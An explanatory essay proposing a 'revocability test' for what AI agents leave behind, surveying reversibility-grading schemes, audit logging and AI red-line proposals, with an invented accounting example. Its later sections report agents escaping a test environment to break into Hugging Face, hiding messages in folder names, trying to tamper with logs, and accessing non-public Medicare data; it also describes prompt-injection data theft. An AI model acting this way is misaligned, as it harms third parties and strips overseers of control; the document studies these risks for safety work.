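# Revocability as a Test for What AI Agents Leave Behind

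## What the revocability test asks

The revocability test is a proposed rule for judging what an AI agent leaves behind when it finishes a task. A leftover is acceptable, and counts as supervised, only if the person or organisation the agent works for can find it and undo it. The rule is for AI systems whose work has effects that outlast the conversation, because they write files, run programs, change databases and send messages.

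An agent here is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Lawyers have long used "principal" for the person a human agent serves. *Law-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, extends this usage to AI agents and argues that they should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law.

An artifact is anything the agent created or changed that still exists after the task ends, and persistence means that it still exists. The definition of an artifact is deliberately broad and includes a report in a folder, a password that still works, a program that starts automatically at midnight, and a database row with a new number in it. Some artifacts keep having effects on their own. Access rights do nothing by themselves, but they let somebody else act later.

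### An invented example

The following case is invented. A company tells an agent to reconcile its supplier accounts, which means comparing the company's own ledger with the statements its suppliers send and correcting the differences. The agent does the work and reports that it has finished. It leaves:

- a script that runs every night and repeats the comparison;
- an access token (a string of characters that works as a password for software) for the accounting database, which the agent has also passed to a helper agent;
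- 240 database rows with changed values;
- 30 emails, sent to suppliers;
- one file of account data, exported from the accounting system.

The company asked for the reconciliation and gave no instructions about these five things. None of them looks sinister, and a human bookkeeper might well have left something similar. But a manager who wanted to restore everything to how it was the day before would have to undo each one differently, and might not be able to undo the emails at all.

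### Finding and undoing

Write A for the set of everything the agent left, F for the set of things the principal can find, and U for the set of things the principal can undo. The agent's work passes the test when every member of A lies in both F and U:

A ⊆ F ∩ U

To find an artifact, the principal must be able to learn that it exists, where it is and that the agent put it there. To undo it, the principal must be able to withdraw or reverse it with authority and means it already has. If the principal would need a supplier's goodwill, a court order or the agent's consent, somebody else holds the power to undo it.

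The conditions can fail separately. Anyone at the company can find the 30 emails in the sent folder, but nobody there can make the suppliers forget what they read. The nightly script may have the opposite problem. It takes seconds to delete, but if it runs under an account nobody checks, it could keep running for years.

The test's requirement that the company find every artifact is the harder of the two conditions to prove. The company can show that it can cancel the token by cancelling it. It has no comparable way to show that its list of artifacts is complete, because any missing item would be one that nobody has noticed.

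*Can You Undo It?* (2026), a paper on permission policies for agents, says that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act on its own. According to the paper, a defensible claim of restoration needs the relevant earlier state, the authority to restore it, a recovery path that somebody has verified, protection for later work, and a boundary that excludes irreversible effects outside the system. For the 240 rows, the company must have the old values, the right to write them back, and a procedure it has checked, and it must not overwrite anything a clerk has entered since. If a payment has already gone out because of a changed figure, restoring the old figure will not return the money.

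A principal can easily be wrong about having this power. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate ordinary on-screen applications, traces part of the problem to what people expect of an undo button. In a traditional program, the button reverts the program's own memory. But an agent that works across several applications causes effects outside any one of them, and restoring a saved state does not undo those effects. The system's rollback dialog therefore has to mark whatever it cannot automatically put right, so that the user does not mistake a partial undo for a complete one. The revocability test is likewise about what the principal can actually do, whatever the screen suggests. The answer can also change over time. For example, a company that keeps its backups for a month loses some of its power to undo when the month ends.

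### Revocable, reversible, authorised

The test has to distinguish three properties that discussions of agents often confuse. An artifact is revocable if the principal can withdraw or undo it. A change is reversible if someone, not necessarily the principal, can restore the earlier state. An action is authorised if the principal agreed to it. Any one of these can hold without the other two.

Take the token that the agent passed to its helper, and suppose that the company never agreed to this. An administrator can cancel the token at any time, so the access is revocable. If the helper has already read the ledger, though, nobody can return to the state in which it had not. Cancelling the token ends the access from now on and leaves the past as it was. (Any copies the helper made are artifacts in their own right, and the principal has to be able to find and undo those too.)

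An example of a change that is only reversible would be the agent logging in to a supplier's customer portal, unasked, and changing the company's delivery address. The portal locks the field after each change. The supplier's staff can restore the old address in a minute, but the company can't, and it never approved the change.

Authorisation without either of the others is the most familiar case. The company tells the agent to delete an archive of old invoices, knowing that no other copy exists. The agent obeys, and the archive cannot be recovered. *Task-State Governance* gives deleting account archives as an example of an irreversible action, and the owner's consent does not make it reversible.

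This matters because approval is the easiest of the three to obtain and document, so it is the most tempting to substitute for the others. Signing off on a plan does not give someone the means to undo it. An agent can also pass the revocability test without consent, for example by leaving behind fifty scripts that nobody wanted but that are clearly labelled and easy to remove. It has still gone beyond its instructions.

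### Why a rule-maker would want such a test

Several proposals for restricting advanced AI would forbid systems from copying themselves or escaping the environment their operators run them in. Any such ban must distinguish the ordinary things an agent leaves behind from the dangerous ones. A saved report, which nobody wants to forbid, and a hidden running copy of the agent both begin as data that an agent wrote to a disk and left there.

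The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, lists clarity as one of three desirable properties of a prohibition: the forbidden behaviour should be "well-defined and measurable". The group's list of possible prohibitions starts with self-replication, on the ground that it undermines human control, particularly where systems evade shutdown. But copying is only one way to lose control. A copy of the agent that the company can locate and delete may take away less control than a small script that nobody can find. A rule-maker worried about control therefore has reason to consider the principal's power over the artifact as well as the kind of artifact it is.

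Anthony Aguirre makes a similar demand in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay on keeping AI under human control. He wants definitions of prohibited development to be "as crisp as possible", with practical verification and enforcement. He prefers a limit on computation, which inspectors can count. Persistence is harder to measure because ten megabytes of agent-written data might be a spreadsheet or a program that sends the company's passwords to a stranger.

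Words of degree do not fill the gap very well. The blogger starship006 (2024) discusses a different rule, which would bar AI systems from playing a "major role" in improving other AI systems, and expects the boundary between major and minor contributions to be either far too restrictive or far too weak. A ban on "excessive" or "unsupervised" persistence would be open to the same objection unless it defined the adjective. Revocability is more definite, because an inspector can check it by asking the company for its list of what the agent left, picking an item and watching somebody remove it. The resulting line could still be too strict or too lax.

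### What the proposals actually restrict

The best-known wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the Beijing meeting, the signatories said that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This wording limits what a system is able to do, so it is broader than a rule about any particular copy. The exception depends on human authorisation, not on whether the copy or improvement can be found and undone.

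An agent's copy can therefore breach the Beijing wording but pass the revocability test, or the reverse. Suppose an agent starts a second copy of itself inside the company's own cloud account without asking. This breaches the red line, but the copy meets both conditions of the test because the company can see it in its control panel and delete it. Suppose instead that the company approves and helps with the release of a copy that anyone may download. The red line allows this, but the copy fails the test as soon as strangers have it, because the company cannot find or delete their copies. A rule-maker who worries about both cases would have to require both approval and revocability.

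The Global Call for AI Red Lines opened for signature at the United Nations in September 2025. Its organisers offer examples of red lines without endorsing any of them. One example repeats the Beijing idea, with "explicit human authorization" as the exception. Another would prohibit developing systems that nobody can immediately terminate once meaningful human control is lost. Termination comes closer to revocability, but it stops only the system itself. If the company in the invented example shuts its agent down, the script still runs that night and the token still opens the database. The organisers cite irreversible harm as a reason for having red lines, but they do not use reversibility to decide which artifacts may stay.

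*A Narrow Path*, a plan for averting human extinction from AI, is stricter about consent. As starship006 summarises it, the plan sets four safety conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level. None of them concerns whether an AI's actions can be undone. The campaign group ControlAI, which describes the plan as its own policy proposal, carried these ideas into its advice to the United States government, *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). The response would have a regulator prohibit "unauthorised replication" and would bar systems from reaching external networks "even with authorisation" if the regulator judged the scope unsafe. A principal's agreement is therefore not always enough. The regulator decides based on what it judges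 safe by design, regardless of whether the principal could clean up afterwards.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes controls at an earlier stage. Under Article I of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states would agree not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), and Article V requires large clusters of AI chips to be kept in declared and monitored facilities. A state that discovers a run above the limit must report it and halt it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach is verifiable because AI chips are expensive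 and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. These provisions govern how powerful systems come into existence, so they don't cover a script left behind by an accounting agent.

None of these provisions uses the ability to undo something as the criterion for whether it may persist. The revocability test in its present form has no canonical source. It combines policy proposals' concern about copying and escape with software engineering's idea of recovery.

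### Abortable plans

The nearest earlier statement in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is *Abortable plans*, a short entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. He wrote it for Arbital, an online reference work, and last updated it in March 2016. Yudkowsky defines abortable plans as plans that people can readily switch to having "very low net impact on the world".

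His example is an AI told to paint a car pink. The AI begins by building tiny self-replicating machines to do the painting. If somebody presses a shutdown button, the AI stops, but the machines it has already built may carry on. An AI with an abort button would have built them so that a single instruction, at any moment, makes them all quietly destroy themselves, including those made by other machines. The half-finished plan and the abort together should leave the world almost as it was.

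The nightly script illustrates the gap between shutdown and abort. Yudkowsky also explicitly covers copies of copies, which matters for the helper agent because cancelling the token is not enough if the helper has used it to issue further tokens.

The revocability test requires the principal to have an inventory of the artifacts. Yudkowsky's condition doesn't separately require that anyone be able to find them, because an abort instruction can reach every machine without anybody knowing where the machines are. That is an advantage when the artifacts are numerous and moving. But the owner of the car has to trust the mechanism, because without a list they couldn't distinguish a machine that failed to receive the instruction from one that never existed.

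The standards also differ. Low net impact presumably tolerates a car that is half pink, but a company that wants its 240 rows back wants the old values restored in all of them. In both cases, the AI has to prepare before it acts. The AI that builds machines must design self-destruction into the first one, and the accounting agent must save the old values before it changes the first row.

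## Grading an action by how far it can be undone

An agent can save an earlier state only while that state still exists. The difficulty of undoing an action therefore has to be judged before the agent acts, while there is still time to make a copy, consult a manager or drop the idea. Several research groups proposed grading schemes in 2026. The groups agree on how to grade reading a file but disagree on how to grade sending an email.

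### Five classes

Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, set out five grades in *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026). They grade a tool call, a single request from the agent to a piece of software, and assume the call does what the agent asked.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
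| R1, restorable | The principal puts back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen replaced | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things belong here | Ask every time |
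| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it, as with disclosure or the loss of an only copy | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one, so a call that edits a private file and mails the result to a customer is R4 even if the file is fully backed up.

R1 comes closest to the revocability test. It requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the principal already has the power to restore that state, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. For example, it may show the old balance to an accountant who has no right to edit the ledger, a week after the supplier has read the new balance.

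A backup does not help meet the third requirement. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe an agent that sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it. The withdrawal succeeds, but it does not undo what the supplier has already done in response to the offer. They conclude that the only available control is to decide beforehand whether and when outsiders can see the effect.

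Saving the old state can lower an action's grade. For this, *Can You Undo It?* requires the company to declare what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep it. The classifying program must then receive confirmation of the copy before the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the action keeps its original grade. Confirmation does not guarantee that the old state can be fully restored, because the program does not make the backup or carry out the restoration, and it cannot check whether the copy is complete.

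### Grading the supplier accounts

In the invented example, the 30 emails are R4. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in that class, even where the sender can later delete the stored message. Under their suggested policy, the agent would have written the emails and left them for a person to send.

The 240 changed rows probably start at R4 too, since that is the registry label for a general tool that writes to a database. If the company saves the old values first and its staff can write them back, the rows drop to R1. The saved values can restore only the rows, so any payment, disclosure or automatic process that a changed figure triggers needs its own grade.

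The access token is graded R3, because every change to access or credentials is at least R3. This looks severe for something an administrator can cancel in seconds, and the token's existence doesn't by itself fail the revocability test. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines recovery that needs a human with a blanket treatment of access. The blanket treatment makes more sense as a warning about what the holder of a token can do before anyone cancels it. If the helper agent belongs to another company, handing over the token also discloses a secret, which raises the grade to R4.

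The exported file is R1 while it stays on the company's own storage, since deleting it undoes the export. It becomes R4 if the agent sends it to an outsider.

The nightly script is harder to grade. Writing it to disk is R1 for the same reason as the file, but the script will keep making calls at midnight, when nobody is grading them. Since the worst effect sets the class, a cautious grader would class the script by the worst thing it will do. A script that only compares two ledgers and writes a private report could stay at R1, while one that emails suppliers about each discrepancy is R4 from the start.

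Suppose the accounting system in the example automatically notifies a supplier whenever somebody edits the supplier's row. Waghmare and Sufi's current convention is to grade such an edit by how recoverable it is and leave out the incidental notice. A reviewer who counts the notice would give a higher grade. The revocability test has to count it, because the agent's work left behind a delivered notice that the company cannot take back.

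### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers and published the results as a registry. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By this classification, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible, and fewer than one in six allow exact restoration. These are draft judgements that they made with AI assistance. The figures are for tools rather than uses, so they don't estimate how often working agents do irreversible things.

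Sufi, a co-author of the scheme, then reviewed a sample of 150 draft labels from the registry. He rated 148 and left two unrated for lack of evidence about how the tools worked. Of the 148 ratings, 75 (about half) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. An AI system had proposed 139 of the ratings, and Sufi approved those in batches. Waghmare and Sufi rightly do not treat the results as a measure of accuracy or as independent agreement.

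Sufi kept 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels, moving 15 of those tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The differences included assumptions about whether outsiders might be watching and who could carry out the recovery. Those assumptions concern the second and third requirements for restoration, which depend on the company as much as on the tool. It seems fairly easy to tell that a tool does nothing or does something permanent. It is much harder to tell from a tool's description whether a particular principal could undo its effects exactly, and the revocability test depends on that judgment.

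The classifying program returned the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules, but the authors derived the expected answers from those same rules. The checks therefore show that the program follows its rules, not that the rules are right.

### What the tools' own labels reveal

An easier way to grade tools would be to rely on what their suppliers declare. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. MCP lets a supplier attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. They cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties.

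According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), a tool without hints is assumed by default to be one that may make destructive changes, may do further damage if called again and may reach outsiders. Hints are unverified, so software should also distrust those from any server it has no reason to trust. Such a server can describe a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. None of the four hints covers whether anyone can undo the call.

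To measure how much this loses, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools with open-world effects became R4. Among the rest, non-destructive tools became R1 and destructive ones R3. They could compare 481 of their 536 tools, and the converted class differed from the registry label for 118. The converted class was higher in 85 cases and lower in 33. No combination of hints produces R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were misclassified by the registry's standard.

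The cases where the hints gave a lower grade than the registry are more worrying. For 20 tools, the hints would have let the agent act without approval where the registry required it, and ten of these were tools that the registry places in R4 and the hints place in R0. For 41 other tools, the hints would have required approval where the registry would not. The registry is itself a draft, so nobody can say which grade was right in each case.

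Counting the hints also overstates how informative they are. Trofimov and Novikov collected the declarations of 98,291 MCP tools in July 2026, without calling any of them. About three quarters carried at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45 per cent of all the tools and set all four hints on every one. Publishers had set the "destructive" hint on 65.8 per cent of tools. But that hint has no meaning on a read-only tool, and after excluding those, Trofimov and Novikov found a usable answer on 12.9 per cent. Only 3.1 per cent were declared destructive.

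### When harmless calls combine

Even a correct label describes only one tool at a time. The MCP maintainers point out that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. They borrow programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta". An agent that can read private data, encounters untrusted text and can send messages outside is open to data theft, because the untrusted text can contain instructions that the agent follows.

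The exported account data could escape without any call that looks like sending. Reading the ledger and fetching a web page are both R0. But an agent that has read the ledger can put a balance into the web address it requests, which gives the balance to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi therefore added a guard that tracks the whole session. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any later call that could carry data out, unless the company has approved every destination.

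They tested the guard on recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two public benchmarks, all with one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark contained planted hostile instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and they could link its success to a particular action in 29. The guard would have paused all 29 actions for approval, while a simple rule that separates writes from reads would have paused 18. The extra coverage added few approval requests. In the other 1,209 runs, which had no attack, the guard requested approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, both about 1.6 requests per run.

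The gain of 11 depends entirely on treating a web visit as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard also caught 18. A recording continues as it originally did whatever the guard would have decided, so it can't show how the agent or the user would have responded to a pause. Saving copies of old files first would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because the recordings contained little for such copies to protect.

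### POLAR and the search for a way back

A grade of R1 or R2 implies that a route back exists, but it does not specify the route for a particular sequence of actions. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) have a program look for the route before the agent acts. They designed it for small agents in well-defined settings such as airline bookings.

For each setting, a person first writes a catalogue of how every tool affects every kind of record. Each entry gives one of five relations. The first three relations each have a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, for the cataloguer's confidence in the entry.

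- Another tool exactly reverses this one. The score is *w*.
- The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds. The score is *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
- Another tool partly makes up for this one, at a loss *ℓ* such as a cancellation fee. The score is *w* × (1 − *ℓ*).
- The tool uses up something that nobody can replace. The score is 0.
- The effect reaches an outside party. The score is 0.

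When the agent proposes to change something, POLAR goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks up an undo step for each, checking any conditions against the current database. If it finds a step for every call, it joins the steps into an inverse sequence π, a candidate plan for getting back. If it cannot, it reports where the search failed. The score of a sequence is the score of its weakest step:

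φ(π) = min φ(u), over every step u in π

The program refuses the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accounting agent proposes three actions. It will add a draft entry, which another tool deletes exactly (*w* = 1.00). It will correct a balance, which it can change back while the month's books are open (*w* = 0.99). It will also book a courier, which it can cancel for a fee (*w* = 0.95, *ℓ* = 0.10). The courier step scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so

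φ = min(1.00, 0.99, 0.855) = 0.855

and the plan passes. If the books closed yesterday, the second step scores 0, and so does the plan. If the books are open but the loss on the courier rises to 0.20, the third step scores 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and POLAR refuses the plan on account of a courier.

Because a plan's score is the minimum of its steps' scores, one irreversible step is enough to stop it, whatever the other steps score. Twenty courier bookings also score 0.855, the same as one, although the company would pay twenty cancellation fees. POLAR adds up the losses, but it uses the total only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

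The score is not the probability that recovery will succeed. The program never runs the inverse sequence, and the tested version does not simulate the state the action would produce. Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis that people can inspect. If the cataloguer forgets to record that a tool also emails the customer, the program can approve a call it should have refused. For the revocability test, the sequence may be more useful than the score, because the company can use it to check that its staff have the rights each step requires.

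### What POLAR's results show

The team tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, setting and method. The benchmark's reward measures how well the agent completed its tasks. With POLAR, the average reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. The clearest gains, of 0.11 to 0.18 points, were for the four weaker models in the airline setting.

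The two strongest models' reward fell in five of six combinations, and for gpt-oss-120B in the shop it dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. This may be because POLAR blocked legitimate requests that a capable agent would often have handled correctly. In the shop, it most often blocked returns and exchanges, because the catalogue recorded them as having outside effects.

It is also unclear whether the search for ways to undo actions produced the gains. No airline tool exactly reverses another, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. So when Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, POLAR refused nearly every change. With one small model, this restricted version raised reward by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The two figures come from separate runs and their margins of error overlap, but they provide no evidence that the inverse search did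 better than refusing nearly every change.

Reward also does not measure prevented harm. POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions across the tests, but nobody independently labelled them as harmful or harmless. The log can look the same whether an agent refused a harmful refund or a good one.

### Is an email reversible?

In *Revisable by Design* (April 2026), Zhai, Li and Wang classify actions for another purpose, which is to work out what happens when a user changes the instructions while the agent is still working. Their four classes are idempotent (here meaning that the action has no external effect), reversible, compensable and irreversible. If new instructions conflict with an action already taken, the agent can abandon an idempotent action without further work, and to undo a reversible one it only has to perform its inverse. A compensable action carries a penalty that no planning can avoid, and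 an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions in full.

This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful in practice. A more capable model still cannot unsend an email, so a company that wants its agent's actions to be easier to undo has to give the agent different tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. If eight of an agent's ten tools qualify, the ratio is 0.8. They infer that at least a fifth of the agent's actions should be expected to carry unavoidable costs. That follows only if the agent uses the other two tools for at least a fifth of its actions. It might never use them, or it might use one of them, such as email, for most of its actions.

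In the experiments, an algorithm that undid work only from the first conflicting action onwards discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, with similar quality. The tools were simulated, and the experimenters had labelled each one with its class in advance. The result shows how much completed work an agent can keep when it has good labels, but not how it would get them.

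The classes look much like R0, R1, R2 and R4, but they produce a different answer for the supplier emails. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, who divide tools into pure, read, write and destructive, count it as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. Applying each scheme's definitions to four actions gives the following:

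| Action | *Can You Undo It?* | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues | Kovalenko and Redchych |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the company's ledger | R0 | No entry needed | Idempotent | Read |
| Change a private record, with the old value saved and a tool to restore it | R1 | Reversible | Reversible | Write |
| Make a paid booking that is cancellable for a known fee | R2 | Compensable | Compensable | Destructive |
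| Email a supplier | R4 | Irreversible, score 0 | Compensable | Destructive |

The disagreement about email comes from asking different questions. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the agent can still reach an outcome the user will accept, and a correction may well be enough for that. The revocability test is whether the principal can undo what the agent did. A correction leaves the supplier with both emails, so R4 is the better guide for this test.

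### What a tool's name leaves out

A grade attached to a tool's name has to cover every use of the tool. Waghmare and Sufi grade each tool by its broadest effect and lower the grade only for forms of the call that they have specifically identified. A database query that starts with SELECT may still call a function that writes, so they do not accept SELECT as proof that the query only reads. In the review of their labels, the AI had suggested R0 for a browser search tool and missed an option that saves the results to a file.

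How far an action can be undone can depend on the circumstances, even when its name and arguments stay the same. The registry gives an R1 label to saving a set of changes in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, but that label did not hold during an unfinished merge. The draft in a closed browser tab was recoverable in some set-ups and lost in others.

Agents can have the same trouble with names. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to ask before destructive calls. A model that never saw the tools' declared effects learned to rely on the names of the tools used in training, and it asked much less often when the names were new. Adding the effects to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

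Other problems arise between calls. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same moment. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. The flight tool's grade would have shown this, but neither tool's grade covers the budget. They also describe an agent that pays an invoice and gets no reply. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. The five classes don't help here because they assume the call succeeded.

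Trofimov and Novikov therefore reject a single scale from reversible to irreversible. Additions to a counter give the same total in any order, but repeating one by mistake makes the total wrong. Deleting a record twice is harmless, but it can matter whether the deletion comes before or after somebody's edit. A company cleaning up after an agent needs to know whether the agent's actions can be safely reordered or repeated, as well as whether they have inverses.

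In the invented company, the agent might use one tool for every change to a supplier's row, whether it is correcting the spelling of a street or replacing the bank account number that tonight's payment run will use. A saved copy can restore either row tomorrow morning, but by then the second change will have sent the company's money to the wrong account. To foresee this, the company would have to check the arguments passed to the tool and which other systems read the row overnight.

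## Finding what the agent left and cutting off its access

Once the accounting agent reports that it has finished, the company can work only from the records that exist. Saved copies of 240 old balances don't help much if nobody knows which rows they belong to or whether a payment run has already used the new figures.

### What a record has to contain

To undo a change properly, the company needs to know which action made it, what was there before, and what has happened since because of it. Suppose the agent changed one supplier's balance from €4,200 to €2,400. A useful record might look like this, again with invented details:

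| Part of the record | Entry for the changed balance | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The action that made the artifact | The agent's database call at 14:07, using the reconciliation token | The company can't tell the agent's change from a clerk's |
| The captured earlier state | €4,200 | The company knows the figure is wrong but not what to put back |
| A handle to later effects | An identifier that the evening payment run copied when it read the balance | The company corrects the balance and overlooks the payment |

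Every later action that uses the changed item copies the handle, so a search for the handle turns up whatever relied on the item.

A fuller version of such a record comes from Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored in earlier sessions. They write each stored item as

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Here v is the content, a is the authority that let the item influence an action, and c is the scope within which the agent may use it. The letter m specifies whether and how the item may change, p is its provenance (where it came from and what has happened to it), and r is the recoverability handle, which links the item to the decisions and side effects it influenced. The label k marks the item as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment, and τ is the time.

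Most of their items are things an agent carries from one task to the next, such as memories and permissions, but the fields suit a database row just as well. An update has to keep the old record's history when it adds the new record, since none of the fields holds the earlier state. According to Ding and colleagues, v is the only field that most memory systems store explicitly.

The software has to record the handle when the agent acts. If a company starts recording handles after something has gone wrong, it can only guess at the earlier links, perhaps by comparing timestamps in different logs.

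Research has paid little attention to rollback. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the stages of a stored item's life they address (a work can count under several). They found 269 on retrieving items, 127 on updating them, 88 on auditing their use and 66 on forgetting them. Only 27, about 6 per cent, offered any way of rolling back, which they call the rarest capability. Those 27 include works on reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, so Ding and colleagues think the figure almost certainly overstates the work on outside effects. The counts cover only a selection of research, so they don't measure how many products on sale can roll back.

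### Records the agent cannot rewrite

An agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for listing what it left behind. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They have the harness, the ordinary code that runs between calls to the model, keep the records in a store that the agent cannot modify.

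Each record lists the component that acted, the principal responsible and the authorisation in force, including any approval and how many times the agent has used it. It also lists the inputs and outputs and, for an action, the saved snapshots. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, which is a short fingerprint computed from that record's contents. If somebody later edits or removes a record, the hashes no longer match.

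Existing logs often fall short of this. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded agent runs through a monitoring program. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. One planted line of text also defeated a simple check of the content's origin on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool's reply to the call that requested it worked as a defence.

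Even with an intact log, it can be hard to work out which action caused a problem. On a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2 per cent of cases. Shah and Kathrotia also acknowledge that if an agent acts through a channel the harness doesn't log, there is no record of that action.

Write L for the list of artifacts that the company compiles from its records, and A, as before, for everything the agent left. The list can be wrong in either direction:

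- A \ L contains the artifacts that the company has missed.
- L \ A contains the things on the list that the agent did not leave.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how large A \ L can be, even at a company that builds agents.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July.

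By then Hugging Face had already published its own account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, credits the discovery to monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts and had connected several separate signals. The company then ran AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys, in hours rather than the usual days. (The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first had blocked the work, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used a downloadable model on its own machines instead.)

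Hugging Face had a detailed list of what the agents had done, but still did not know which model was behind the attack or whose agents they were. The agents' principal had not yet noticed that anything was wrong. The revocability test is concerned with the principal's ignorance rather than Hugging Face's.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. According to OpenAI, in late May an internal team saw agents using a shared software store as a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. The store crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

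The clean-up of this one server looks competent, but by 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents had a new message board. They put the messages in folder names, which a search of file contents would miss. OpenAI had trained these agents while the earlier board existed. If they learned to use message boards from that training, the model itself was one of the things left behind, and no inspection of the server would have found it.

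Reconstructing the whole episode took much longer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour, and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used the board between 7 and 13 July. He adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs, which is a good reason to keep the records where agents cannot write.

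### How OpenAI learned of the Medicare access

The Australian case took longer to discover, and nobody at the affected agency noticed it. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public data on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the date as 18 June.

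Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) shows that the company began looking only after the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the access.

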